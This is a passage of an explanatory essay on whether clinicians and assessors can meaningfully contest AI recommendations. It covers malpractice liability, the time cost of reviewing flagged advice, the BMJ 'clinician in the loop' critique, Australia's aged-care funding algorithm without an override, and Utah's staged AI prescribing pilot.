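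The study covers a small, selected set of cases. Its 31 entries include duplicates because the researchers counted a case again when a second database listed it. Lawsuits also take years, and use of AI has grown since 2024, so the absence of malpractice cases doesn't mean doctors are safe from them. The absence still suggests that a hospital concerned about patients' ability to contest AI should look beyond the tools its own doctors use.

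### The record of a disagreement

Doctors' fear of being sued affects patients even if few claims reach court. In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) cite research in which worried doctors ordered more tests, referred more patients and avoided some kinds of work, which raised costs without seeming to improve care. They argue that doctors need to know how accepting or rejecting an AI's output affects their liability, and which of their records could later become evidence.

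When a doctor overrides an AI warning, the system logs it. Suppose she dismisses 1,000 warnings and is right about 990 of them. A lawsuit will concern one of the other ten, and the log will show that she dismissed the AI's warning. The 990 good decisions may never come up. A note made at the time, such as "simple cyst, unchanged for three years", would defend her much better than a blank field, though it takes longer to write.

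Mansi and colleagues base this concern on general research about malpractice and did not survey doctors about override logs. If the worry is common, some doctors will accept advice they doubt, and others will pick the vaguest reason on the menu. Both would spoil the records that developers hope to learn from.

### Half an hour a day

Disagreeing also takes time. Suppose, for illustration, that a clinician receives 60 recommendations a day, the system flags ten for a closer look, and probing each takes three minutes. Probing the flagged ten would take half an hour a day, the length of one and a half American primary care appointments, and probing all 60 would take three hours.

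The measured time per case varies widely with the task. Doctors in the prescribing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues took less than a minute and a half per case, while those in the Tool to Teammate trial took more than ten minutes, which included making the diagnosis. Neither figure comes from a working ward, where doctors also have to find the patient's record and deal with interruptions.

Whether half an hour is worth spending depends on how many mistakes it prevents. The time needed to catch one mistake is

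minutes per probe / (share of flagged advice that is wrong × share of those mistakes the clinician catches).

If one flagged recommendation in ten is wrong and she catches half of the mistakes, each catch takes 3 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 60 minutes. If the system flags more selectively, so that three in ten flagged recommendations are wrong, each catch takes 20 minutes. An hour is well spent on catching a missed clot in the lung, but it is a long time to spend on catching a slightly low dose of a cholesterol drug. A hospital that wants clinicians to probe more should therefore start by improving what the system flags.

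The software can also make one choice easier than the other. If accepting the advice takes one click and overriding it requires a typed reason, a tired doctor has a motive to accept that is unrelated to the patient. Asking for a short reason for either choice, at least in flagged high-stakes cases, would remove that bias but require a little more typing.

### The BMJ critique

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 15 May 2026) describes a case involving both liability and workload. An endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule with ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, but an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's rating could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the endocrinologist overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify the lack of a biopsy. If the AI was right, the patient suffers from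 the delay and the endocrinologist may be liable for it.

They argue that regulators' reliance on a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. This reliance assumes that doctors who already have too little time and attention can treat patients and also reliably find the errors of complex systems. Much of the evidence on wrong advice supports their argument, including the mammography experiment and the trial with AI-trained physicians.

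The best reply is that an imperfect check can still be worth having. In the simulated intensive care ward, for example, physicians would have stopped most of the unsafe doses. If an AI gives 20 harmful recommendations in every 1,000 and clinicians stop half of them, 10 reach patients instead of 20.

That reply works only if everyone else stays as careful as before. If the developer tests less thoroughly because a doctor will check the output, and harmful recommendations rise to 50, then 25 reach patients, which is worse than a carefully tested system with no check. The European rules partly guard against this by giving developers their own duties. The American exemption offers less protection, because it frees software from regulation partly on the expectation that a clinician will review its output.

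### An algorithm that assessors could not override

In Australia, people with clinical training take part in deciding how much government-funded support older people receive at home, but they can't change the result. An algorithm has set the level of support since 1 November 2025. An assessor visits, asks questions and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. A rules-based algorithm then places the person in a funding level, according to ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page from the national audit office. The algorithm allocates money and does not recommend treatment, so it is only partly comparable to a sepsis tool.

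The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported in a 2026 video on Dailymotion that assessors were told in May 2025, and in training, that they could override the result. The manual published on the day the system started withdrew that power. The department's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) confirms the restriction. It allows overrides for a few purposes, such as short-term restorative care, end-of-life care and some moves into residential care, but assessors "should not use the override function" to change someone's continuing level of home support. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported that a Senate hearing heard the government had decided on this before the 2024–25 budget, about a year before the training the ABC described.

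The ABC's examples include a woman with vascular dementia whose result recorded no impairment, and a man with motor neurone disease who needed oxygen to breathe but did not get the highest level of support. About 800 people had asked for a review since November, compared with fewer than 200 in the whole previous financial year. Aged Care Guide reports some of the outcomes. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59% of the decisions they ruled on. People with strong grounds are more likely to ask for a review and to persist with it, so this figure is not the algorithm's overall error rate.

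The government argues that everyone should face the same rules. In *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio Perth* (2026), the aged care minister said that the old system had long waits and did not assess people by the same criteria. The argument is serious, because if assessors can override freely, two people with the same needs may receive different amounts of money just because one had a more generous assessor. But a government can limit that unfairness without banning overrides, by requiring reasons for each one and checking the assessors who override most.

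The department had hired a firm, Taylor Fry, to review data from a 2023 trial with 22,002 assessments. The reviewers thought it prudent to run such a classification for a period before using it to determine funding. They took into account that a person might still make the final decision, and they did not examine whether the system was good enough to work without one.

Politicians and officials have since pushed for change:

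- In July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with the government opposed, as Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. Aged Care Insite adds that the bill would also require clearer decision notices and allow backdated reassessments.
- On 26 October the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman recommended a legal power to replace clinically inappropriate results, but did not test how often results were wrong.
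- In late November a Senate committee also called for an override law, as reported in Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

The government has promised a narrower review route for exceptional circumstances and expects to open it in January 2027. Until then, an assessor who thinks a result is wrong can influence it mainly through the answers she enters. That may tempt her to exaggerate a problem to get the level of support she thinks is right, which would hide the disagreement and corrupt the data.

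### Reducing review in stages

Utah is removing physicians from some decisions more gradually. A pilot that began there on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical drugs, and review loosens as the number of patients grows (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

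| Patients | Physician's role | What an objection can do |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Stop it before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Correct it, perhaps after treatment has begun |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Correct the sampled cases and reveal patterns |

Physicians have the most power to object when the least is known about how the AI performs. In Australia, there was no power to change the level of home support, even at the start. Utah also chose a condition in which mistakes are seldom dangerous and a doctor can usually correct them.

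The numbers are still small for finding rare errors. If the AI made a serious mistake in one prescription out of 100, the chance of seeing none would be 37% among the first 100 patients and less than 1% among the first 500. For a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000, those chances would be 90% and 61%. Those stages may be adequate for acne cream, but a pilot with blood thinners would need far more patients at each stage. Once physicians only audit a weekly sample, most patients will have no clinician who could disagree with the AI on their behalf.

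### What an organisation has to provide

A clinician can be present at every decision and still be unable to contest any of them. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* cites work by van de Sande and colleagues in which meaningful oversight depends on four things: enough knowledge, room to think, the authority to decide, and interventions that have an effect. For a hospital, that means providing at least the following:

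- **Authority.** The clinician can reject or change a recommendation before it affects the patient, without first getting permission from a manager. For decisions that an insurer or a government agency makes, she needs a named person there who can reverse the result.
- **Time.** Managers count probing as work. If the system flags ten cases a day, the rota has to include the half hour, or the hospital has to accept fewer flags.
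- **A channel for objections.** Someone who can change the system reads them, and tells the clinician what happened. A quick override for an obvious error should stay separate from a longer report about a pattern.
- **Protection from blame.** The hospital judges an override by what the clinician knew at the time. It does not discipline her because the AI later proved right, or rank doctors by how often they agree with it.

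Protection from blame is the hardest to provide, because a hospital that promises not to punish a reasonable override can't guarantee that a court will agree. It can pay for the clinician's legal defence and record how often the AI's warnings are false. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, people blamed the radiologist less for missing the brain bleed when they knew the AI's error rate. The protection must not cover a doctor who dismisses every warning unread, because she isn't contesting the AI's advice. The hospital should treat her like one who accepts every recommendation unread.
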